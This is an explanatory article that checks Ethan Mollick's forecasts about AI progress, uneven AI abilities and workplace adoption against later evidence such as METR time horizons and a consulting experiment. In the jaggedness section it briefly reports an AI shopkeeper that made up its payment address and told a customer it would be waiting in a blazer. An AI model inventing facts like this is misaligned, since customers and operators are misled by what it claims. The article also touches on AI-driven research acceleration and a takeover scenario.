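# Ethan Mollick's forecasts on AI capability and workplace adoption, 2023–2025, checked against events

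## Who Ethan Mollick is and how his claims can be scored

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and one of the most widely read popular writers on artificial intelligence (AI) at work. His earlier research was mostly about startups. His faculty profile, Wharton's *Ethan Mollick*, lists a study of crowdfunded companies, written with Jason Greenberg, in which firms with a single founder outlived firms with a founding team. He also co-founded a startup and spent years building games in which students launch a pretend startup.

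Mollick turned his attention to AI after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He writes about it in a newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, and in two bestselling books, *Co-Intelligence* (April 2024) and *Co-Existence* (October 2026). *Time* magazine put him on its 2024 list of the hundred most important people in AI, and he has advised the White House and Fortune 500 companies, according to WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025). Between 2023 and 2025 he forecast how fast AI would improve, how uneven its abilities would be and how it would affect work. Much of what he forecast could be checked by December 2026.

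### Interests and access

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who interviewed Mollick for the newsletter *Ground Truths*, says in his introduction that Mollick tests every new model independently and "is not funded by any of the AI companies" (Topol and Mollick, 2026, *Ethan Mollick on AI*). Topol was introducing a guest, so his statement carries less weight than a signed disclosure would. Mollick's Wharton profile says that he "advises numerous organizations" but doesn't name them. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, adds that he advises a number of startups and communicates regularly with industry leaders.

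None of this contradicts Topol, since a startup or a bank can pay for advice without being an AI company. But the advisory work probably skews what Mollick sees, because organisations that seek out a famous AI enthusiast are likely to be keener on AI than the average employer. This matters when he generalises about how quickly workplaces are changing.

He also gets new models before the public does, and he says so. He wrote *GPT-5* (2025), *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) after using the model in question before its launch. Companies choose who gets this access and can stop offering it, so a reviewer has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Early access also makes it harder to credit him with foresight, because if he has already used an unreleased model, his predictions about the next few months partly describe what he has seen.

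Mollick also has a stake in AI progress being fast, because he is selling a book, *Co-Existence* (2026), whose website presents AI capabilities as "doubling every few months". His post looking back over the period, *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), is also the book's launch announcement. But in the same post he calls AI "still quite a bad long-form writer" and describes its abilities as no less uneven than they were 30 months earlier. Most of his factual statements are easy to check, but his assessments of his own record need outside evidence.

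### What "AI" meant in 2023

Most of Mollick's early claims are about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and produces text in reply to a written request. Mollick describes it as the best model in the world from its release until early 2024, and says he had it in mind while writing *Co-Intelligence*. It is therefore fair to judge his 2023 claims about what AI could or couldn't do against GPT-4, even where a model released two years later makes them look wrong.

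Many people were using ChatGPT's free version, which ran on the older and weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 required a subscription or a particular mode of Microsoft's Bing search engine, where it was free. In a comparison that Mollick cited at the time, GPT-4 scored 83% on neurosurgery board exams, GPT-3.5 scored 62% and Google's Bard 44%. So a reader who tried the free chatbot in mid-2023 and found Mollick's descriptions overexcited may have been testing a different model from the one he described.

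GPT-4 soon became outdated as a baseline. By October 2026, Mollick had counted 180 models that were better than GPT-4 was at its release, 19 of them small enough to run on a modern smartphone.

### Four kinds of statement

Some of Mollick's claims are dated predictions that can be checked against events. Rana el Kaliouby, hosting Masters of Scale's *Your ‘AI crisis’ is totally normal but you’ll be fine*, predicted a lot of "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots, for 2025. Mollick disagreed: "I don’t think we see AI with body in 2025." Because he was answering a forecast of "a lot", the sensible reading is that such robots would not become a common sight. If "see" means "exist anywhere", he was wrong before the year began, since robots running on language models had already been demonstrated.

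Scenarios are harder to prove wrong. *Co-Intelligence* lays out four possible futures for AI, including one titled "Slow Growth", and the set as a whole fails only if events fall outside all four. If Mollick suggests elsewhere in his writing that one of them is more likely, that is the claim to check.

Mollick also gives working rules, such as "always invite AI to the table", by which he means trying AI on every task that law and ethics allow. He told Masters of Scale that this was the thing in the book he had been "most right about". But the rule can't be scored as a forecast, because it is advice and doesn't predict anything. Testing it would take an experiment, like the one on consultants that Mollick helped to run, to see whether people who follow the rule do better than people who don't. On the podcast, he argued for the rule by saying that nobody has a manual for these systems and that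 people give up on them after one failure. Those reasons make the rule plausible but don't show that it works.

Mollick's rules also turn into forecasts as other people repeat them. *Co-Intelligence* presents "This is the worst AI you will ever use" as a working assumption. The College Board's *AI Scholar Ethan Mollick on the Future of Learning with Jeremy Singer* repeats the line and adds that capabilities "are only going up from here", which is a prediction.

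The hardest claims to score are readings of present evidence that imply a trend. In November 2025, after trying Google's Gemini 3, Mollick wrote that the era of the chatbot was "turning into the era of the digital coworker", a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog. Because the sentence is about the present, it can be read as a description of one model if the trend stalls and as a forecast if it continues. The solution is to score it twice, first on whether Gemini 3 built its own research environment and debated statistical methods with him, as he described, and then on whether ordinary workplaces later saw the same thing.

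The Substack essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes this habit in a later post, "The Shape of the Thing", where Mollick used the word "exponential" eight times. It argues that the word makes a strong and specific claim about the shape of a curve, and that Mollick based this claim on six AI-made pictures of otters, a 15-second video and five charts of rising scores.

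### From wording to verdict

Scoring starts with the exact words and the date of publication, since both tend to drift in retelling. The next step is to write down what would have counted against the claim, using only its wording and what people knew at the time. Then comes what happened, from sources other than Mollick wherever they exist. The verdict is one of five:

- borne out: events match the wording, including the date if it has one
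- partly borne out: some of the claim held and some didn't, or good sources disagree
- not borne out: the thing that would have counted against it happened
- too vague to score: no outcome would clearly have counted against it
- still open: the claim could fail, but its date hasn't arrived or the evidence isn't in

Claims that combine several predictions have to be split before they are scored, because otherwise the part that came true tends to make the whole claim look correct. A claim that was already true when it was published gets no credit as a forecast.

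A search found no independent scorecard of Mollick's forecasts.

### A worked case: the Homework Apocalypse

On 1 July 2023 Mollick published *The Homework Apocalypse*, a warning to teachers about the coming school year. A University of Nicosia blog had reposted the essay by 10 July, which confirms the timing. Mollick wrote that the apocalypse was "coming this Fall, as AI becomes ubiquitous among students". He compared AI with the pocket calculator, which spread over about a decade and gave mathematics teachers time to adapt. He predicted that what happened to mathematics would now happen to nearly every subject at every level, "a transformation without the delay", starting "as soon as school is back in session".

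There are two main predictions here, one about students and one about schools. A survey from around the end of 2023 would have counted against the first if it had found that most students had not used AI for school. The second fails if, a year on, teachers were still setting and marking much the same work.

In *Post-apocalyptic education*, published on 30 August 2024, Mollick cited a representative American survey from eight months earlier, in which 82% of undergraduates and 72% of school pupils had used AI for school. The survey therefore dates from about the end of the autumn term, which is the right moment. (On Masters of Scale he gave 70% for both groups and credited a Walton survey, perhaps a different edition.) Of the students who used AI, 56% had used it for help with writing assignments. If that share was the same for pupils and undergraduates, between 40% and 46% of all students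 had done so.

Another survey found much lower use among the younger group. When the Pew Research Center questioned Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2023, only 13% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A year later the figure was 26%. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, but the use of other chatbots is unlikely to explain the gap between 13% and 72%. The claim about students is therefore partly borne out. "Ubiquitous" looks right for undergraduates, if having used AI at all is enough, but doubtful for schoolchildren.

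The prediction that schools would be transformed without delay did worse, and the best evidence against it comes from Mollick himself. In *Post-apocalyptic education* he wrote "My prophecy has come true" and then, almost immediately, "remarkably little has changed as a result". The prediction was not borne out, because few teachers had changed how they taught or assessed.

Mollick could count the whole prediction as a success partly because he restated it. In the 2024 version, the prediction was that AI "could complete most traditional homework assignments", which would make them useless for learning and assessment. This claim about what AI can do is much safer than one about what schools would do by Christmas. The restated version is also the one people remember. The College Board, for example, introduces Mollick as the person who predicted the homework apocalypse.

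Part of the restated version was already true before GPT-4. Mollick cites research at Rutgers University which found that doing homework raised test grades for 86% of students in 2008 but only 45% in 2017, because by then more than half were copying answers from the internet. He conceded in 2024 that the homework apocalypse "may even have happened before generative AI".

Homework can still be useful when students do it with AI. In an experiment at a Turkish high school that Mollick described, students who used ordinary ChatGPT got better homework marks but scored 17% worse on the final exam, while believing they had learned a lot. Students who used a version instructed to act as a tutor also got better homework marks, and their exam scores didn't fall. In a very large programming class at Stanford, ChatGPT use raised exam grades. The damage seems to depend on how students use the tool, a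 condition missing from both versions of the prediction.

Mollick says schools changed so little because teachers wrongly think they can spot AI writing and students wrongly think that getting help is the same as learning. Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, points to the history of classroom technology. On a podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute, he drew on interviews with 120 teachers and students to argue that new classroom tools, from filmstrips and radio to smartphones, tend to extend old habits and usually bring modest gains. In July 2023, that history was a reason to expect students to change faster than schools.

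Mollick made two smaller predictions in the essay. He was "sure" that in-class essays would come back in style as a stop-gap. He gave no date, so the prediction is still open, though by his own account few teachers had made the switch after a year. He also wrote, in capital letters, that there was no way to detect GPT-4's output. By 2024 he was saying, more carefully, that no detector combined high accuracy with no risk of false accusations, especially after a student had reworked the text through several prompts. He had decent support for this version, including studies in which teachers and the editors of linguistics journals failed to tell AI writing from human writing. Those studies can't show that detection is impossible, so the 2023 claim is only partly borne out.

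## "The worst AI you will ever use" and the four scenarios

The last of the four rules for working with AI in *Co-Intelligence* is to assume that "this is the worst AI you will ever use". Mollick meant it as a rule for planning, so that people deciding what to hand over to AI would expect the current model's weaknesses to shrink and not build a strategy on them. One reader's *Book Review (mini)* calls the line a refrain. By October 2026 Mollick was treating it as a prediction that had come true.

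On 20 October 2026, in *30 Months on the Exponential*, Mollick called the line "literally true at every moment since". His main evidence is that twenty models have held the lead since GPT-4 lost it, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. He also cites the 180 models that now beat the original GPT-4, 19 of which can run on a phone.

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, compiled these figures for Mollick. He gave it a couple of sentences of suggestions, and it did the research, charts and citations in minutes. It also found that he had miscounted the months between his two books. He credits the chart of task lengths to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so readers can check those numbers. The counts of twenty leaders and 180 models are plausible but rough. He names no ranking for them, which matters because whether a model is "better than GPT-4" depends on the test, and Claude was comparing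 its own maker's models with those of competitors.

The list of leaders is also weak evidence for the slogan. A model takes the lead only by beating the previous leader, so any such list would show improvement even if progress were slow. The slogan would have been false at the frontier only if the best model had disappeared without an equal replacement, for example because a regulator banned it or its maker couldn't afford to run it. METR's measurements, which don't depend on Mollick or Claude, show large gains over the same period.

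### Ordinary users

The slogan is about the AI "you" will use, but most people don't use the best model. Willison has collected Mollick's remarks on this over several years. In December 2023 Mollick reported that almost everyone in his audiences raised a hand when he asked who had used the free ChatGPT, but almost no one did when he asked about GPT-4. Three months later he wrote that in every group he spoke to, much less than 20% had even tried a GPT-4-class model. AI wasn't getting worse for these people, but they weren't seeing much of the progress.

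In August 2025 some users went backwards. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, one name for several models of very different strength, with software choosing which of them answered. Mollick complained that people who didn't pay to choose a model, or didn't know which to choose, would sometimes get the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available", possibly within a single conversation. He pointed to a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which GPT-5 came first at its high setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal one. By that ranking, someone who switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could end up with a worse AI than the one they had left, which is exactly what the slogan rules out. ("One of the worst" was probably an exaggeration, since a model can rank below GPT-4.1 and still beat the GPT-4 of 2023.)

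Something similar had happened on phones, where iPhone owners who came to Apple's AI features from ChatGPT were getting a less capable AI. Mollick tried an early version of the features in July 2024 and concluded that small models "really lack the horsepower to do anything super interesting".

Falling prices have since made such steps down easier to avoid. Mollick reports that the cost of one correct answer on GPQA, an exam of science questions hard enough to stump graduate students, fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750.

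The slogan has held for the best available model, though not literally for every user at every moment. It was also a fairly safe prediction, because software rarely gets worse for long. Mollick's predictions about how fast AI would improve were riskier.

### Four futures and one ordering

*Co-Intelligence* ends with four possible futures. In "As Good as It Gets", AI stops improving, but society still has to cope with convincing fakes and the changes to work that GPT-4 had already made possible. In "Slow Growth", AI gets steadily better at a pace that people and institutions can adapt to. In "Exponential Growth", the gains keep compounding, partly because AI helps build better AI. Machines eventually do so much human work that shorter working weeks or a universal basic income become serious options. In "The Machine God", AI surpasses people and human dominance ends.

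According to Knowledge at Wharton, Mollick said in a webinar about the book that the first and last scenarios were unlikely and the middle two were the most likely. The magazine describes those two as linear and exponential growth. He didn't choose between them, so he shouldn't get credit for predicting exponential growth, if that is what happened. Events so far could have disproved only his claim that AI wouldn't stall.

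That claim was less obvious in April 2024 than it looks today. METR estimates that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out a year later, had the same time horizon of about four minutes. By this measure the frontier had hardly moved in the year before the book came out, and a reader could reasonably have expected the "As Good as It Gets" scenario.

### Eight doublings

To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's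 o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

Mollick's post describes a rise from four-minute tasks to 17-hour tasks by April 2026. That is a 255-fold increase, almost exactly eight doublings (a factor of 256), so his arithmetic is right. The doubling time depends on the start date. Counting from GPT-4's release, the rise took 37 months, or one doubling every 4.6 months. Counting from March 2024, when the frontier was still at four minutes, it took 25 months, or one doubling every 3.1 months.

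Eight doublings between two points don't show that growth was exponential, since a straight line can also join them. A better test is to extend the March 2023 and April 2025 figures by a year under different assumptions and compare the results with what happened.

| Assumption about growth after April 2025 | Predicted horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| No further growth | 1.8 hours |
| Linear: the same minutes gained per month as in 2023–2025 | 2.7 hours |
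| Doubling every seven months, METR's trend since 2019 | 6.0 hours |
| Doubling every 5.2 months, the rate of 2023–2025 | 9.0 hours |
| Figure reported by Mollick | 17 hours |

The stagnation and linear growth projections are far too low, and even the faster exponential is too low. But the 17-hour estimate is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. METR had also enlarged its task set since the o3 estimate, which makes the comparison less exact. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would reduce 17 hours to about 11.

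Even so, the linear prediction was too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is almost twice what linear growth would have given two months later. The growth rate is also more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

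Mollick wrote in October that "the benchmark ran out", and that other studies, which he didn't name, suggested a figure of 17 weeks or more. Seventeen 40-hour working weeks are 680 hours, 40 times the 17 hours he gives for April. That would mean doubling about every five weeks since April, compared with every 3.1 months before, so the other studies were probably measuring something different. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

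*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier METR update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November finding doesn't rule out such a slowdown, because growth can remain exponential at a lower rate.

Cotra, who works at METR, made a more testable forecast. In January 2026 she gave a median estimate of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March she thought she had been much too cautious. The 17 hours that Mollick gives for April was already above her 20th percentile, with eight months of the year left. Her forecast could have been wrong in either direction by a measurable amount, whereas almost any steady improvement would have fitted one of Mollick's two likely scenarios.

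### Is "exponential" the right word?

METR's time horizons avoid one objection to Mollick's use of "exponential". *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that four of the charts he published in March 2026 show percentages, which can't exceed 100. The curve he drew through scores on GDPval, a test that compares AI with human experts, would have passed 100% around 21 April. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, suits such data better, and Mollick had conceded in a post on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement. The objection is right about those charts. Time horizons have no such ceiling, although any one set of tasks eventually runs out of hard ones.

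A subtler problem is that the doublings aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About three of Mollick's eight doublings, from 4 minutes to 32, fall in this easier range. If anything, this makes the later five more impressive, but "doubled eight times" describes task length better than AI ability.

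The growth also looks different outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence that three had sped up, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed and no outside tools, rose in a straight line. Mollick's ordering has been right so far, because AI didn't stall. His third scenario has been partly right, because growth was exponential on METR's tasks, but there is less good evidence for other kinds of work.

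### What a time horizon leaves out

A 17-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 17 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate also varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

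One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

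METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff thought none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap may be wider still in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours isn't a METR measurement. Naam derived it from a composite index of other tests, and some of the gap may come from that conversion, though only an enormous error could explain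 all of it. The comparison also includes little or no data from Anthropic.

The third scenario in *Co-Intelligence* is mostly about society. Its consequences depend on whether employers reorganise work around AI and how much human labour they still need afterwards. The benchmark measures neither, and horizons could keep doubling for years without changing the length of the working week, so the evidence has to come from data on adoption and jobs.

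### The Olympiad forecasts

*Co-Existence* opens with a forecast that was far too cautious, which Mollick (2026) recounts in *The Next Phase of AI*, an excerpt from the book. In a 2022 tournament, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school-age students. The median answer was 2035 among forecasters with strong track records and 2030 among AI specialists. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, ten years ahead of the first group's median and five ahead of the second's.

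This is good evidence that well-informed people underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about progress in general, because Mollick chose the example after the result was known, and it comes from one of the fields where AI has improved fastest. It also doesn't show that he was a better forecaster than the tournament's participants, who predicted a year and were wrong, because his four scenarios included no dates to check.

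### Why the machine god is still open

The fourth scenario hadn't happened by December 2026, which fits Mollick's view that it was unlikely. But he set no deadline, and the evidence that it could still happen has become harder to dismiss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at the company was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If each generation of AI makes the next one arrive sooner, the third scenario could turn into the fourth. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

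The assessment changed some forecasts quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the assessment, the most bullish of them gave even odds of reaching that point before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the OpenAI and Google data, in which AI's performance on real work is lower and slower to improve than the forecasts assume.

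The disagreement is largely about whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to choosing what to research. Models still fall short at this on METR's judgment tasks. Even if an AI did research better than every scientist at Anthropic in 2027, that wouldn't settle whether the fourth scenario had arrived, because people could still decide what the AI was allowed to do.

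## The jagged frontier and what later models changed

An AI model has what Mollick calls a jagged profile if, for example, it can do a day's programming but scores philosophical arguments worse than people do. The term comes from a September 2023 working paper that he and eight co-authors wrote about an experiment at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2023) argued that the boundary of what AI does well doesn't follow how hard tasks are for people, so two tasks that look equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. Mollick's example at the time was that GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but kept missing the length when he asked for a poem of exactly 50 words, because it handles text in chunks called tokens, which don't line up with words.

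### The consulting experiment

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants, most of them early in their careers. BCG collected the data, while the academic researchers advised on the design and analysed the results. The team registered the conditions, outcomes and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards.

Each consultant did one of two tasks. In the first, 385 consultants had 90 minutes to develop a new shoe for a fictional company, in 18 steps that included proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The team had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was useful for such work. In the second, 373 consultants had up to an hour to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but interview notes contained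 details that changed the answer. The team adjusted this task until GPT-4 got it wrong when given only the instructions and files.

The consultants first did a task similar to the main one without AI, to establish a baseline. The experiment then randomly assigned them to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. Good performance earned recognition that could affect bonuses and promotion. In 2026 *Organization Science* published a revised version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, with one of the headline numbers changed.

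| Result | 2023 working paper | 2026 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed, AI users against others | 12.2% more | 12.2% more |
| Time to reach the last shoe task | 25.1% faster | 25.1% faster |
| Quality gain, GPT-4 alone | 38% | 29.9% |
| Quality gain, GPT-4 with overview | 42.5% | 33.9% |
| Brand question right, no AI | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Brand question right, GPT-4 alone | 70% | 70.6% |
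| Brand question right, GPT-4 with overview | 60% | 60% |

The "40% higher quality" that Mollick publicised came from the working paper. In the published version the average gain is 32%, probably because the answers were marked again. Two people from BCG or a business school graded each answer for the working paper, and three business students did so for the published version. The gain depends a lot on who marks the answers and what they look for. Design students with footwear experience, marking all 18 answers, put it at 36% and 39% for the two AI groups. When such graders rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% and 14%.

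Dell'Acqua and colleagues also reported that AI helped weaker consultants more. Those in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 43% with AI, and those in the top half by 17%. The published version has the same pattern but omits these percentages from its text. They aren't pure effects of AI, since they compare people with their own earlier scores on a different task.

 Low scorers tend to do better the second time even without help, so some of the difference is probably regression to the mean.

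On the brand question, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. (The published abstract says "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%.) They also finished faster, and graders who didn't know the right answer found their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. The prompting overview seems to have lowered accuracy further, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

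The experiment shows that tasks like this existed for GPT-4, but not how common they were, because the team tested only one and had designed it so that the model would make mistakes. The team also didn't mention a jagged frontier when it registered the study in advance, and added that interpretation later.

### What Mollick expected next

When the working paper came out, Mollick wrote that the frontier was expanding and that he was "very confident" at least two companies would release models more powerful than GPT-4 within a year. That forecast had a clear deadline, and it came true. In *Gradually, then Suddenly* (July 2024), Mollick described asking AI to turn an old PDF into a graph of camera sales. GPT-4 had produced nonsense, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it almost flawlessly.

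His expectation that the frontier would stay uneven is harder to date. The working paper said that AI's effects on work would be uneven, but his clearest statement that jaggedness itself would last came in December 2025. By then he had seen two more years of models, so that statement deserves less credit as a forecast.

He also expected that people would have to learn where the frontier ran, and advised them to do it by using AI a lot. The experiment supports the need to learn this but not any particular method, since a short training course didn't help on the brand question. In July 2024 he suggested a more systematic approach, keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can't quite do yet and trying them again on each new model. His example was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery, which no AI could do, though "they are getting closer".

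The evidence on that example is mixed, and the claim that AI was getting closer is still open. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 wrote six games for a tiny keyboard from a single prompt, including one about cracking a safe, and Mollick found them fun. Making such games is at least close to making a puzzle. But a mystery also needs a good story, and Mollick wrote in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (June 2026) that AI still "has difficulty telling good stories". Since "satisfying" depends on the reader, a fair test would have people solve mysteries without knowing who wrote them.

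### Tasks that moved inside

Models improved most in mathematics. The working paper gave basic maths as an example of a task that was surprisingly hard for language models, and less than two years later experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Much of the improvement came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train them partly on problems whose answers can be checked, as many in mathematics can. Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer quoted in the published version, argues that this training makes abilities "spike" around checkable subjects, which would make the frontier uneven in a new way.

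Later models also seem to have improved at writing poems with strict rules. In June 2026 Mollick reported that an earlier Fable model had written a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word began with "s". This involves the same sort of constraint as writing a 50-word poem, though it is a different test.

The most useful check would be to repeat the brand question with newer models. The published version reports results only for GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. A current model would probably notice the details in the interview notes, since Fable 5.2 now works through much longer and messier material. But a repeat would also need human participants, because the original finding was about people trusting a wrong answer.

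### One label for very different models

In April 2025 Mollick wrote *On Jagged AGI*, about OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. According to the passage quoted in the German newsletter post *Ist ChatGPT o3 schon klüger als wir alle?*, o3 often failed one brainteaser but could solve much harder ones. Mollick said he didn't know whether such models counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he considered "Jagged AGI" a credible description. He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change work, but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them.

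Nineteen months later he gave Fable 5.2 the same label. This time he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and said the model was "almost" there. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. Because he gave both o3 and Fable 5.2 the same label, readers can learn little from it about how much AI improved between them.

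Mollick did change his account of the gaps, which he said were no longer about "simple errors or hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works, and he found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI models. But the first version was dull, the second was a childish game, and some interpretations of poems ignored what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and Fable then fixed it within minutes. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

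Business tasks show a similar change. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes an AI shopkeeper that made up its payment address, sold metal cubes at a loss and told a customer it would be waiting in a navy blazer. Fable 5.2, asked to start a business, screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a newsletter for equipment sales reps. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan had a team of MBA students produced it. The test showed good planning, but he stopped it before the business launched, so it did not show whether Fable could run the business.

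Simple errors hadn't disappeared either. *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a newsletter post about an earlier Fable model, reported that the model still couldn't count fingers. Three weeks before Mollick's November post, the website for his book listed tasks outside the frontier that included counting objects in a picture, staying consistent in a long conversation, and knowing when to say "I don't know". The book may describe older models, but the evidence only partly supports his claim about simple errors.

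### Why one weak step matters

In *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), Mollick explained why jaggedness could matter even for very capable models. A job usually has many steps, and AI can't take over the whole job if it keeps failing at one of them. Suppose AI gets nine steps right 99% of the time and a tenth only half the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the job correctly about 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise that only to 50%, but bringing the weak one up to 99% would raise it to about 90%. Progress on whole jobs can therefore come in what Mollick calls "lurches", when developers fix the weak step.

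His best example was a set of 12 Cochrane reviews, which summarise the medical evidence on a question. GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated them in two days, work that would have taken people about 12 years in total, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. That weakness came more from its tools and permissions than from its intelligence, and it was already lessening a year later, when Fable 5.2 prompted Mollick for permission to start sending records requests to local governments.

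Other bottlenecks in the essay, such as the time needed to recruit patients for a drug trial, would slow even an AI with no weaknesses. They are good reasons to expect slow change, but they aren't evidence of jaggedness.

The Remote Labor Index tests the argument without relying on Mollick's judgement. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, three months after AI had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This more than sixteenfold rise in 13 months looks like a lurch, but we can't tell from two scores which bottleneck broke.

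In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could "reliably do weeks worth of human work" with proper guidance. But GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% on the index. Unless guidance makes an enormous difference, "reliably" is too strong for freelance work in general.

### Could progress have been smooth?

One objection to the jagged frontier is that no result could disprove it, since every AI model succeeds at some things and fails at others. Even the Remote Labor Index doesn't settle this, because the failed projects might be the hardest ones.

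If progress had been smooth, with AI finding tasks hard in the same order as people do, a model that won Olympiad gold would have had no trouble counting objects in a picture. Models would have failed mostly at the tasks that take skilled people longest, and each new model would have handled longer ones. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) describe another smooth outcome, an AGI that performs consistently well across domains, which they say developers increasingly aim for.

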